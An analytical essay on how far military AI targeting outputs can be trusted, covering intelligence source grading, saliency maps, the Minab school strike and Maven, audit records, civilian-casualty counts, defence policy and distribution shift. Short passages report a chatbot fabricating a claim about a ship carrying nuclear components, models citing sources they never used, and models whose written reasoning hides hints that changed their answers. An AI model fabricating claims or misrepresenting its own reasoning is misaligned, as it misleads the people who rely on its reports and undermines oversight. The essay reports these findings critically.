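NATO countries grade the source and the information separately, using a scheme that grew out of British naval intelligence:

| Source | Meaning | Information | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
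| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

An implausible rumour from a dependable agent might get a B5, while a known liar's story that other sources confirm might get an E1. A grade of 1 requires confidence that the confirming information came from a different source, so the two alerts from one photograph should not get it.

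In practice, people struggle to assign the grades independently. Baker, McKendry and Mace examined US Army reports in 1968 and found that most grades were matching pairs such as B2 or C3, which suggests that the graders were recording one judgement twice. Michael Samet found in 1975 that army intelligence officers also differed widely in the probabilities they attached to the same grades.

Mandel, Irwin and colleagues tested professional intelligence analysts more recently, in *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy* (2023). In two experiments, 25 and 27 analysts saw combinations of grades and judged how likely the information was to be accurate. The more the letter and the number conflicted, the less the analysts agreed with each other, and the less consistent they were when they saw the same combination again. The samples were small, and the analysts judged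 grades without any actual reports. But they were least consistent on conflicting grades, which are the reason for having two scales.

Software can add another error if programmers convert the letters A to F into the numbers 1 to 6, because a new source that nobody has assessed then ranks below a source known to lie. F and 6 mean that the evidence for a grade is missing, so they belong outside the ranking. A unit could give the other grades a clearer meaning by checking, for example, how many of its past B2 reports were true.

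### Why a classifier's score has no readable reason

The box on the screen can be traced back to a photograph and a model. In a narrow sense this trail is complete, because an engineer who has both can rerun the calculation, get the same score and print every multiplication along the way.

A printout of an image classifier's calculation wouldn't explain much. A medium-sized classifier has about 25 million parameters, and no line of the calculation is a statement like "there is a launch tube on the back". Training adjusts the parameters automatically, so nobody wrote a rule for recognising a launcher. In a hand-written decision tree, by contrast, each branch is a condition that a person can read and dispute.

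Explanation methods are meant to fill this gap. One of the simplest is to cover part of the picture and run the classifier again. Suppose the vehicle's score is 0.82. Covering the trees lowers it to 0.80, and covering the rear of the vehicle lowers it to 0.31. Repeating this across the picture produces a heat map showing which areas affect the score most.

Such a map can expose a bad basis for a score. In *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin showed this with a classifier they had deliberately trained badly. In its training pictures, all the wolves had snow in the background and none of the huskies did. The explanation highlighted the snow. A launcher detector that reacts to snow, or to the fence around a base, would be unreliable in the same way, and ordinary tests might not reveal the flaw if the test pictures had the same backgrounds.

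A map that highlights the vehicle is weaker evidence that the classifier is working properly. It shows which parts of the image affect the output, but not why. The rear of the vehicle might matter because of a launch tube or because of a crane arm that looks like one. Some maps don't show even that much. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced trained parameters with random numbers, which destroys everything a network has learned, and some popular methods still produced nearly the same maps. Bilodeau and colleagues proved in 2024 that several widely used methods can do no better than guessing at predicting how a model's output would change with its input.

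An explanation also adds no new observation of the road. It changes the probability that a launcher is there only if alerts with one kind of map are right more often than alerts with another, and a unit would have to measure that from checked cases.

### Citations written by language models

A language model can give a readable reason and a list of sources, but it generates both the same way as the rest of its answer. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) mentions a special operations analyst whose chatbot invented a claim that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. US forces nearly boarded the ship as a result.

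A citation may point to a document that doesn't exist, though tools that can link only to files in their own store largely prevent this. A more persistent problem is a citation to a real document that doesn't support the claim. *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu et al., 2025) split models' answers to medical questions into single statements and checked each against the cited source. Depending on the model, between 50 and 90 percent of answers were not fully supported. Even when GPT-4o could search the web, about 30 percent of its statements lacked support.

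Other kinds of questions gave similar results. *DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit of AI search and research tools, found that 40 to 80 percent of citations were accurate, depending on the tool. In 2025, journalists reviewed about 3,000 answers to news questions for the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, and found serious sourcing problems in 31 percent. All these models have newer successors, which may do better, and none of the tests used intelligence reports, so a unit would need to test its own tool on its own files. Even with a good rate, citations would still need checking. If 90 percent of citations support their claims, a summary with 20 citations will contain two bad ones on average, and only about one such summary in eight will have none (0.9^20, if the errors are independent).

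A cited document can also support an answer without having been used to produce it. A model may answer from what it learned in training and then attach a document that happens to agree. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2025) and estimate that it affected up to 57 percent of the citations in their experiments.

A model's written reasoning has the same weakness. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put hints to the answers into test questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25 percent of those cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 percent.

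For an officer who wants to know whether a claim is true, whether the cited report supports it matters more than whether the model used the report. A recent, sound report that contains the claim is good evidence even if the model found it after answering. But a model that looks for a document to match its answer may pass over others that contradict it. The officer also shouldn't count the model's answer and the cited report as two sources. A rough test of whether the model used the report is to remove it and run the request again. If the answer is unchanged, the model probably didn't depend on that report.

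### The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis, describes three strikes in quick succession. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and called their parents to collect them. The second strike hit that room. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults.

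The school shared a block with a base of the Revolutionary Guards' navy and had once been part of it. Satellite images that The New York Times examined show that a fence separated the two by 2016. The watchtowers near the building were gone, three public entrances had opened, and there was a sports field on the asphalt.

The target record did not reflect any of this. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which maintains the military's main target data, had sent Central Command the building's record with a code marking it as a military target, and officers there used the record to produce coordinates. When such data are old, intelligence officers are supposed to update them with recent imagery from another agency. In March, investigators did not yet know why the old information had not been checked.

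Accounts differ on how old the intelligence was. *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a Chinese news agency report that relays CNN, includes the school among targets with intelligence about ten years old. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a figure of seven years for the imagery. An image from early 2016 or before might have shown one undivided compound, but one from 2019 would have shown a separate building, probably with a playground, since Torpey describes a 2018 image with painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. If the seven-year figure is right, age alone doesn't explain the mistake, and someone either failed to recognise a school or wasn't looking for one.

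One analyst noticed the changes and in 2019 recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to the target database, so the remarks never reached the people who prepared the strike. According to The Decoder, reviewers looked at the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the entry. The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years late.

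In a letter to the defense secretary, US Senator Kaine (2026) complained that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". If each reviewer relied on the same record, each new approval had a likelihood ratio close to 1, like the second alert from the same photograph. Just Security points out that a lawyer's review would not have caught the error either if it relied on the DIA's classification. The American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 is a precedent. The CIA had misidentified the building using outdated maps, and military planners assumed that the agency had verified it.

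The Minab data was known to be old. CNN reported in July that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that information on Iranian targets was out of date, and Common Dreams quotes a warning that the information "needed to be re-vetted". Two of CNN's sources said the commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency". Analysts under pressure to supply targets quickly had updated the most threatening ones first, such as missile launchers and aircraft. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that the alerts were built into the platform for developing targets.

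These articles need tracing too. The Chinese report, Common Dreams and The New Arab all relay the same CNN story, which rests on three anonymous sources, so they count as one report. For the 2019 note, The Decoder credits the Los Angeles Times and Torpey credits Bloomberg, but The Decoder also mentions the DIA's reply to Bloomberg, which suggests that both accounts go back to one article. The evidence for outdated data is broader. *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* (Ali and Stewart, 2026), a Reuters report, draws on two sources of its own, though these may have been describing the same preliminary inquiry as the Times's sources.

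### The role of Maven and the state of the inquiry

In March, officials told the Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the deadly school strike in Iran and that human error was more probable. Albergotti (2026) went further in the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, arguing that AI would probably not have made this mistake because software can compare old and new satellite images and search public information much faster than analysts can.

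The account had changed by September. Officials involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg of three failures: over-reliance on Maven, bad intelligence and outdated imagery. According to Torpey, the Minab site was entered into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. It isn't clear why some users expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions.

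If Maven didn't check for stale data at all, the lack of a warning had a likelihood ratio of 1, so it was no evidence that the record was sound, although it seemed to be to those users. According to CNN's sources, the databases did carry warnings, so Maven may not have displayed them. Public accounts don't establish whether it did.

Palantir said it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. These have reportedly caught some anomalies.

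The March and September accounts are compatible if people created the bad record and the software then helped move it onto a strike list quickly. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) similarly argues that the main fault was a poor process for selecting targets, and that AI spreads the effects of bad data faster and more widely. Just Security adds that a system like Maven could give an old classification "a false aura of analytical confidence". Combining the two accounts in this way seems the most plausible reading, but it relies on anonymous officials, some of whom may have wanted to shift blame to a contractor or away from one.

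The official findings could resolve much of this, but they remain secret. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that a general from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the investigation in April, and that the command has held it since. CNN's sources said nobody had ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts, typically from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. A US official replied that the investigation was meant to replace that stage, and that further delay was necessary because the failures went back years.

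In a letter of 24 July, Kaine asked what formal procedures let analysts report concerns about a target, and what happens after they do. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission said the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. The Pentagon had still not released its own findings by 26 November, according to O'Connor.

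### Evidence that never entered the system

Tracing the Minab recommendation back to the DIA record would have shown that the data was old, as the database warnings apparently did. It would not have led to the analyst's note, because a trace links an output only to the material that went into it, and the note was not part of that material. An officer could have opened every source in the file and found them all consistent.

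To find the note, someone would have had to start from the building and search for anything that contradicted the record, including in systems with no link to the target database. Public sources would have been enough to contradict the record. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps, and Albergotti notes that even a scan of Iranian business listings found it. An image from December 2025 showed people who appeared to be playing in the yard. Few people had the job of searching this way. Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and Torpey reports that no member of the Pentagon's civilian harm teams reviewed the site before the launch.

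Some targeting experts want software to compare every target with public maps and send discrepancies to a person. This check would probably have caught the error at Minab. It would help less with a school that had opened the month before, or a family sheltering in an empty barracks, because there might be no record for the software to find.

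## Audit records and the counting of errors in the field

An output's audit trail is still useful after the decision. If a unit keeps the trail for every output and later records what turned out to be true, it can count how often the system is wrong in the war it is actually fighting.

### What an audit record has to hold

An output is auditable if someone who wasn't there can reconstruct how the system produced it and what people did with it. For one launcher alert, that person needs at least these entries:

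| Entry | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Frame 2,114 of a drone flight, 06:42 on 3 March | An engineer can rerun the case |
| Model version | 4.2 | Versions make different mistakes |
| Threshold | 0.5 | Alerts mean less at a low threshold |
| Score | 0.53 | Testers can check calibration |
| What the user saw | A box marked "launcher", without the score | The officer couldn't tell that this was a borderline case |
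| What the user did | Looked for 8 seconds, then forwarded it | Rejected alerts count as evidence too |
| Outcome | A tanker, according to a patrol on 9 March | Without it there is no error rate |

The outcome entry should include who established the outcome and how, because a patrol's inspection is better evidence than a second look at the same video.

A language model needs a longer record because its answers can vary between runs. The unit has to save the answer itself, along with the full instructions, the documents the model retrieved and the model's settings. If an output relied on a database entry, the record also needs a copy of that entry as it stood that day, since a later correction would overwrite any mistake in it.

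Each output also needs a reference number that stays with it through the nomination, the strike and the damage assessment. Otherwise staff have to match alerts to outcomes by time and place, which is unreliable when two vehicles are parked 30 metres apart.

In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) call for designers to build in auditability from the start, covering every stage of targeting, including the assessment after a strike. Usage records can also show that a tool's use has changed, and a legal review of the original use may not cover the new one. Assaad and Dorsey give the example of Maven, which began as a way to analyse video before operators repurposed it for targeting.

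### From a test rate to an operational rate

The big advantage of counting errors in the field rather than in a prepared test is that the data already contain the real mix of vehicles, so the unit can divide the wrong alerts by all the alerts to get the false discovery rate without estimating a base rate.

Suppose a unit knows the outcome of 400 alerts, and 220 of them (55 percent) were right. Sorting the records by model version shows that version 4.1 was right in 130 of 200 cases (65 percent) and version 4.2 in 90 of 200 (45 percent). The update may have made the detector worse, or the unit may have moved to a road with fewer launchers in the same week. The unit can check whether it moved because the records include the place.

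The unit can also use the scores to work out how many alerts would have been right at a higher threshold. It can't do the same for a lower threshold unless the software saved the scores of vehicles it didn't flag.

### Finding out what was true

The outcome is the hardest entry to fill in. To estimate how many launchers the detector missed, analysts have to review a random sample of the vehicles it did not flag. If it did not flag 9,000 vehicles in a month and the analysts find 3 launchers in a sample of 300, it probably missed about 90, with a 95 percent interval of about 19 to 260. If it correctly flagged 800 launchers that month, its sensitivity could have been from roughly 75 to 98 percent. Even that range may be too high, because camouflage that hides a launcher from the detector may also hide it from the analysts.

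Targets the unit has struck are hard to inspect because they are often in enemy territory and the explosion destroys much of the evidence. A large second explosion suggests that a vehicle carried ammunition, but video from above rarely shows who was inside a collapsed house. If the unit holds its fire, the vehicle drives away and may never be identified.

Even well-documented cases take time to confirm. After the American strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, for which Maven helped find targets, the US military said in late 2024 that two civilian deaths were "more likely than not", according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*. In July 2025, about 17 months after the strikes, it confirmed killing one man, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. His death doesn't by itself show that the software made a mistake, since a detector can correctly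 identify a weapons store and the strike on it can still kill someone living next door. An audit therefore has to record separately whether the software labelled the object correctly and whether the strike harmed civilians.

The force that carried out a strike often judges its outcome. US Africa Command tracked 14 allegations of civilian casualties in Somalia in 2018 and judged two of them credible, according to a document obtained by The Intercept (2019). The document and a former commander's remarks suggested that the command might be classifying all military-aged men killed in its strikes as combatants. Under that rule, if a system wrongly marked a young farmer as a fighter and a strike killed him, the command would count the identification as correct.

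An inquiry can also find mistakes without counting the strike as an error. A 2018 strike in Somalia killed a woman and her young daughter. The Pentagon's investigation found faulty intelligence and rushed, imprecise targeting by a team whose members considered themselves inexperienced, according to The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter*. The investigation still cleared the team, because the strike "complied with the applicable rules of engagement". That may be a fair judgment of whether anyone broke the rules, but recording "complied" as the strike's outcome would make the error rate too low.

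### What 120 checked alerts can show

Suppose a detector raises 1,000 alerts, and the unit establishes the truth about 120 of them and finds that 6 were wrong. The error rate among the checked alerts is 5 percent. The other 880 could all have been right, or all wrong:

lowest possible rate = 6 / 1,000 = 0.6 percent

highest possible rate = (6 + 880) / 1,000 = 88.6 percent

Without some knowledge of how the unit chose the 120, the data can't narrow this range. The economist Charles Manski developed bounds of this kind for surveys with missing answers. Unlike a confidence interval, the range wouldn't narrow if the detector raised more alerts and the unit checked the same share of them.

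Selective checking can bias the measured error rate in either direction. If patrols inspect only vehicles near their own base, where the pictures are sharp, the 5 percent figure is probably too low. If analysts check only the alerts that look doubtful, the figure is probably too high.

A unit can narrow the range by stating an assumption about the unchecked alerts. For example, if they are at most three times as likely to be wrong as the checked ones, the overall error rate is at most 0.12 × 5 + 0.88 × 15, or 13.8 percent. A reader who thinks three is too low can substitute a higher number.

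Random checking replaces the assumption with data. If the unit had chosen the 120 alerts at random and found the same 6 errors, the 95 percent interval for the error rate would run from about 2 to 11 percent. A random check can also correct the estimate from an earlier selective one. Suppose the unit now draws 60 of the remaining 880 alerts at random and finds that 12, or 20 percent, are wrong. That suggests 176 errors among the 880, or 182 among all 1,000 alerts once the original 6 are added. The estimated error rate rises from 5 to 18 percent, with an interval of about 10 to 29 percent.

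The random draw only helps if someone can find out whether the alerts it picks were correct. If 30 of 120 random cases remain unresolved and 6 of the other 90 were wrong, the error rate in the sample is between 5 and 30 percent. Units will be tempted to replace the difficult cases with easier ones, which would make the sample unrepresentative again.

The internal check of Lavender reportedly used a random sample, which is a strength despite doubts about what counted as an error. Checks on the harm from air strikes have been much less systematic. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, a 2020 study of civilian casualty incidents since 2001 found that most had not been investigated.

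### Official and independent counts of civilian harm

Two New York Times investigations show how much the method of checking matters. For *The Uncounted* (2017), Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq. Their systematic sample covered 103 strikes in three areas. They interviewed witnesses, examined the wreckage and satellite images, and gave the coordinates to the American-led coalition to find out which strikes were its own.

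Among 103 coalition strikes in three areas, the reporters found that about one in five had killed civilians. The coalition had acknowledged civilian deaths in 89 of more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq, or one in 157, so the reporters' rate was 31 times as high. Chance can't explain this gap, since the confidence interval for the reporters' rate runs from about 13 to 30 percent. But the three areas were populated, so the rate may not apply to strikes on empty desert.

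The official rate of one in 157, or about 0.6 percent, was calculated as if every strike without a confirmed death were harmless. It is in effect a lower bound, like the one in the alert example, presented as an estimate.

Khan's 2021 investigation examined more than 1,300 of the military's confidential assessments of reported civilian casualties. Military investigators had visited the site in only one case and had interviewed witnesses or survivors in only two. The military's documents attributed 4 percent of the cases to misidentification. At the sites the Times visited, misidentification was a major factor in 17 percent of incidents and accounted for nearly a third of the civilian deaths and injuries. This gap matters more than the death toll for estimating how often targets were misidentified.

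In one of these cases, a 2016 bombing near the Syrian village of Tokhar, the military reported that it had killed 85 fighters. The Times found that the bombs had hit houses where families were sheltering and had killed more than 120 villagers. An auditor who relied on the military's report would have counted the bombing as a success.

The gap between alleged and officially admitted civilian casualties varies by campaign. For the battle of Deir Ezzor in Syria, Airwars puts the minimum likely number of civilian deaths at 695, while the United States admitted fewer than 30. The US military twice rejected one incident there as "non-credible" and reopened it only after press attention. For Mosul, the United States conceded more than a third of the alleged casualties. In Somalia, Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives 91 to 167 civilian deaths, while US forces had confirmed 5.

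Independent counts also have weaknesses. Witnesses may not know who was a fighter, or may prefer not to say. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* points out that outsiders can also attribute a strike to the wrong country, especially where several air forces operate and some do so in secret.

The two kinds of count are most useful when each can correct the other. In 2020 Africa Command told The Intercept (2020) that material from Airwars had led it to re-examine several allegations it had already assessed. In an August 2026 report, the Pentagon accepted that two American strikes in Yemen the year before had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). This kind of correction has become harder in Somalia, where in 2025 Africa Command stopped sharing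 casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm, according to DeCamp's *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026).

### Maven in Somalia

In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published Shabibi's analysis of what happened to civilian harm in Somalia after Maven arrived there in December 2017. It compares alleged American strikes in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures:

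| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Minimum deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, 19 fewer than Airwars recorded.

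The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but the numbers are so small that the rise could be due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and more than one in five of 153 is at least 31. Using 9 and 31, the increase is 6 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 17.

Even a clear increase wouldn't show that Maven was responsible. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised the number of strikes and the harm from each one.

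The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and this is the biggest gap in the data. Some of the 153 may not have involved Maven, and nobody outside the Pentagon can compare strikes that used it with strikes that didn't. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and concludes that there is no evidence AI reduced harm.

That conclusion is right, but the figures don't rule out that Maven reduced harm. They could look the same if Maven had halved the harm per strike while the looser rules more than doubled it. They do count against the claim that falling civilian harm in Somalia proves the software works.

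Bot Mutiny also reports, citing Katrina Manson's book on Maven, that the first models' detection accuracy was below 30 percent, and at times below 10 percent, in new terrain with uncertain conditions. These figures may not apply to Somalia, since the developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from that country. With records of which strikes began with a Maven detection, analysts could run a much better test by comparing aided and unaided strikes in the same months and under the same rules. Even that comparison could mislead if commanders used Maven mainly for the harder cases.

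### What the rules require

The "traceable" principle in the Pentagon's 2020 AI principles requires "relevant personnel" to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, with auditable methods, data sources and documentation. The *DIB AI Principles supporting document*, from the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, had earlier proposed this requirement only for "technical experts". The final wording can also cover the officer using the system. But the principle concerns how people build and understand a system, so a unit could satisfy it without keeping any record of the system's alerts.

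Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit. Scharre (2023) notes that this clause was new in the 2023 version. The Pentagon's test office has to set standards for collecting data after a system enters service. Before senior officials approve an autonomous weapon for use, they must verify that someone will monitor changes in its surroundings, inputs and use.

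However, the directive doesn't apply to systems that "are not weapon systems". Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon does include weapons that point out or rank possible targets for an operator, so a lawyer could dispute whether a targeting platform is exempt. Software like the Maven Smart System passes recommendations to people who then order a strike with a separate weapon, so the most natural reading is that the directive doesn't cover it, though the general AI principles still do.

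A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the 2023 text, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). The firm wrote that this could signal a major change in policy.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027, finished in June 2026, would make the military keep records of "target selection data and logic", as Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. This requirement goes further than the directive because it concerns individual target selections. The draft would also create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It relies on the Pentagon's test office to ensure that systems work under realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's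 funding by two-thirds.

One of NATO's 2021 principles, "explainability and traceability", calls for AI applications to be understandable and transparent, including through reviews of their sources and procedures. British policy, in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), requires that relevant people understand AI systems and their outputs, and that designers build in ways to make this possible. JSP 936, a 2024 directive, sets out how British defence projects should apply the policy. Like the American principle, the NATO and British principles describe a quality systems should have, but they don't specify what a record of one output must contain or what share of outputs someone must check.

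### The costs of keeping and checking records

Secrecy is the most serious objection. A full audit record shows where an army's sensors were looking and what its software failed to recognise, so an enemy who stole it would learn how to hide. Companies also guard the details of their models. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists classification and commercial secrecy among the reasons users can't question an output. Auditors with security clearances can deal with much of this problem, and contracts can guarantee them access to the software. Publishing error rates is harder, because an enemy could use a finding such as "misses most launchers in snow", but that doesn't justify withholding the rates from the army's own commanders.

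Software can save the input, version, threshold, score and display automatically, so people only have to record their reasons and the outcome. Checking takes more time, but a random check can be small. For the 38-day American campaign against Iran, investigating a random 2 percent of the 13,000 strikes would have meant 260 cases, or about seven a day. If 13 of them had been errors, the confidence interval for the error rate would have been about 3 to 8 percent. Seven proper investigations a day is still a lot of work for analysts during a war, and some would have to wait until afterwards.

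Storage is a smaller problem. An hour of compressed high-definition video takes up about 2 gigabytes, so 100 drones flying 20 hours a day would produce about 4 terabytes a day. A large military can afford to store that, though a drone with a weak radio link may be unable to transmit it all. A unit that can't keep everything could save the minutes around each alert, plus the random sample of the rest that it needs to estimate misses.

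Blame may do the most damage to the records, because an officer who expects a prosecutor to read the log has a reason to write as little as possible. The log could also make people reluctant to overrule the software, since a wrong rejection would be recorded under their name, but they could defend a wrong approval by saying they followed the software's advice.

Civil aviation has a partial answer in a system run by NASA, which has let American pilots report their own mistakes since 1976. NASA removes their names, and pilots who report promptly get some protection from penalties, though not for accidents or crimes. A military version could cover near misses and honest errors, while a separate inquiry handled possible violations of the law. Families of the dead would have good reason to object if the reporting system replaced the inquiry.

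### How a late audit helps with the next output

An audit of a strike can change how much an officer trusts the next alert. In the example with 1,000 alerts, an officer who relied on the first 120 checks would have estimated a 95 percent chance that a new alert was right. After the random check, the estimate is 82 percent, although nothing about the new alert has changed.

Audits can also add cases to groups that were too small to use. The unit in the well-studied valley had checked only two alerts from the northern road in snow, and one was right. If it checks 20 more and finds 8 right, then 9 of 22 alerts were right, or 41 percent, with an interval of about 21 to 64 percent. That interval is still wide, but it gives the next officer on that road enough reason to look again before relying on an alert.

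Tracing a single mistake can be useful even before there are enough cases to calculate an error rate. If an audit finds that one alert came from a crane, engineers can search the records for other alerts on cranes. If it finds an outdated database entry, staff can find every pending target that relies on an entry of the same age or from the same source. These searches work only if the records list the sources of each output.

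An audit's usefulness also depends on how soon it is done. The military confirmed al-Rawi's death 17 months after the strikes, and by then an error rate for the version of Maven in use that February would have been a poor guide to the current version. Faults in the surrounding process can last much longer than a software version. The analyst's note about the school in Minab was seven years old when the missiles hit, and a review that found it at any time in those years could still have changed the target record.

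## What happens to these measures when the data change

An error rate measured in May applies to the vehicles and weather the unit encountered that month and the cameras it used. Anyone who relies on it in December assumes that nothing important has changed. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a system and the data it now receives. How much this shift reduces the measures' reliability depends on what has changed.

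### Three kinds of change

Sometimes only the mix of targets changes, which statisticians call label shift. Suppose a unit moves the detector with 90 percent sensitivity and a 5 percent false positive rate from a road where 10 percent of the vehicles are launchers to one where 2 percent are. If the launchers and the other vehicles look the same as before, an alert is still 18 times as probable for a launcher as for any other vehicle. The officer can therefore recalculate the chance that an alert is right from the new base rate, without retesting the detector. That chance falls from 67 to 27 percent.

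Updating the base rate is enough only if the mix of other vehicles stays the same, because the 5 percent false positive rate is an average over all of them. Suppose a tenth of them are cranes, and the detector flags 41 percent of cranes but only 1 percent of the rest. On a road beside a building site, where 30 percent of the other vehicles are cranes, the false positive rate rises to 13 percent and the likelihood ratio drops from 18 to about 7, even though the cranes look the same as before.

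In other cases the inputs look different. Snow covers the vehicles, the drone films from a lower angle, or the unit gets a new camera. This is covariate shift, as long as any given picture is still as likely to show a launcher as before. The detector may do worse on the new pictures. If so, its sensitivity and false positive rate both change, and updating the base rate can't correct the estimate.

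The link between a sign and the fact it indicates can change too, which is known as concept shift. If an army sells its eight-wheeled lorries to building firms, the lorries look the same, but having eight wheels is no longer good evidence that a lorry is military. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that a wall cut the Minab school off from the naval base at some point between 2013 and 2016. After that, a position inside the old perimeter no longer showed that a building was military.

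### One alert before and after

Suppose the base rate stays at 10 percent, but snow cuts the detector's sensitivity from 90 to 60 percent and raises its false positive rate from 5 to 15 percent. These are the results for 10,000 vehicles, of which 1,000 are launchers:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 1,350 | 1,950 |
| Alerts that are right | 900 | 600 |
| Likelihood ratio of an alert | 18 | 4 |
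| Chance that an alert is right | 67% | 31% |
| Chance that a vehicle without an alert is a launcher | 1% | 5% |

The chance that an alert is right falls from two in three to less than one in three. The detector also produces more alerts as it gets worse, so an officer who still believes the old rates could easily mistake the extra alerts for extra launchers.

### Tests under new conditions

The best-known military example is a US Air Force test that Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence officer, described in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with a slanting view. It then had to find several missiles in data from another sensor, which looked almost straight down. The program was right perhaps 25 percent of the time but reported 90 percent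 confidence. Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

The test shows that a confidence score can stay high when accuracy collapses, but not how much of the collapse came from the change in angle, because the sensor and the number of missiles also changed. Simpson didn't give the number of trials. Military Times dates the test to 2021, so the program is long out of date.

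In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) measured the effect of the angle separately. The study used radar pictures from *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), a public data set of 40 civilian vehicle types, and kept the amount of training data fixed. A random guess would be right 2.5 percent of the time.

| Gap to the nearest angle used in training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (one training angle) | 83–89% |
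| 15 degrees | 57% |
| 30 degrees | 39% |
| 45 degrees | 26% |

Training on more angles didn't help when the total number of pictures stayed the same. At a gap of 15 degrees, accuracy ranged from about 37 to 73 percent depending on which angles were involved, so the averages in the table can't be used as a correction formula.

A change of scene lowered accuracy even more. A classifier trained on scenes of open ground was right 96.8 percent of the time on held-back pictures from the same scenes, but only 22.8 percent of the time in factory, urban and woodland scenes. Much of the original score had come from the ground around the vehicles. When Shaya blanked out the vehicles and trained the classifier on the background alone, it still named the right vehicle 75.6 percent of the time in the familiar scenes, but only 6.9 percent of the time in the new ones. When Shaya blanked out the background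 instead, accuracy in the new scenes rose to 30.8 percent.

Shaya also tested what happens when the training pictures cover most vehicles at a given angle but lack a few. With a gap of 45 degrees, the classifier recognised the missing vehicles only 9 percent of the time, and it labelled almost 90 percent of their pictures as a vehicle it had seen at that angle. It had no "unknown" option. It also did well on the vehicles it had seen, so a user would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

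*AegisBench* (2026) used two data sets to test three types of detector that search drone pictures for missing people. In low light, all three had a sensitivity of zero on both data sets, whatever the threshold. The standard test sets for this task contain only calm, clear, well-lit scenes.

The public figures for Maven fit this pattern. York (2024), in *NYT*, relays Bloomberg's report that Maven's accuracy on tanks fell from about 60 percent to 30 percent in snow. The soldiers' 84 percent has no separate figure for snow, so we can't tell how much worse people did in the same weather. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, mentions models that succeeded 70 percent of the time in Afghanistan but 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The models also struggled with Russian tanks that had lost their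 turrets.

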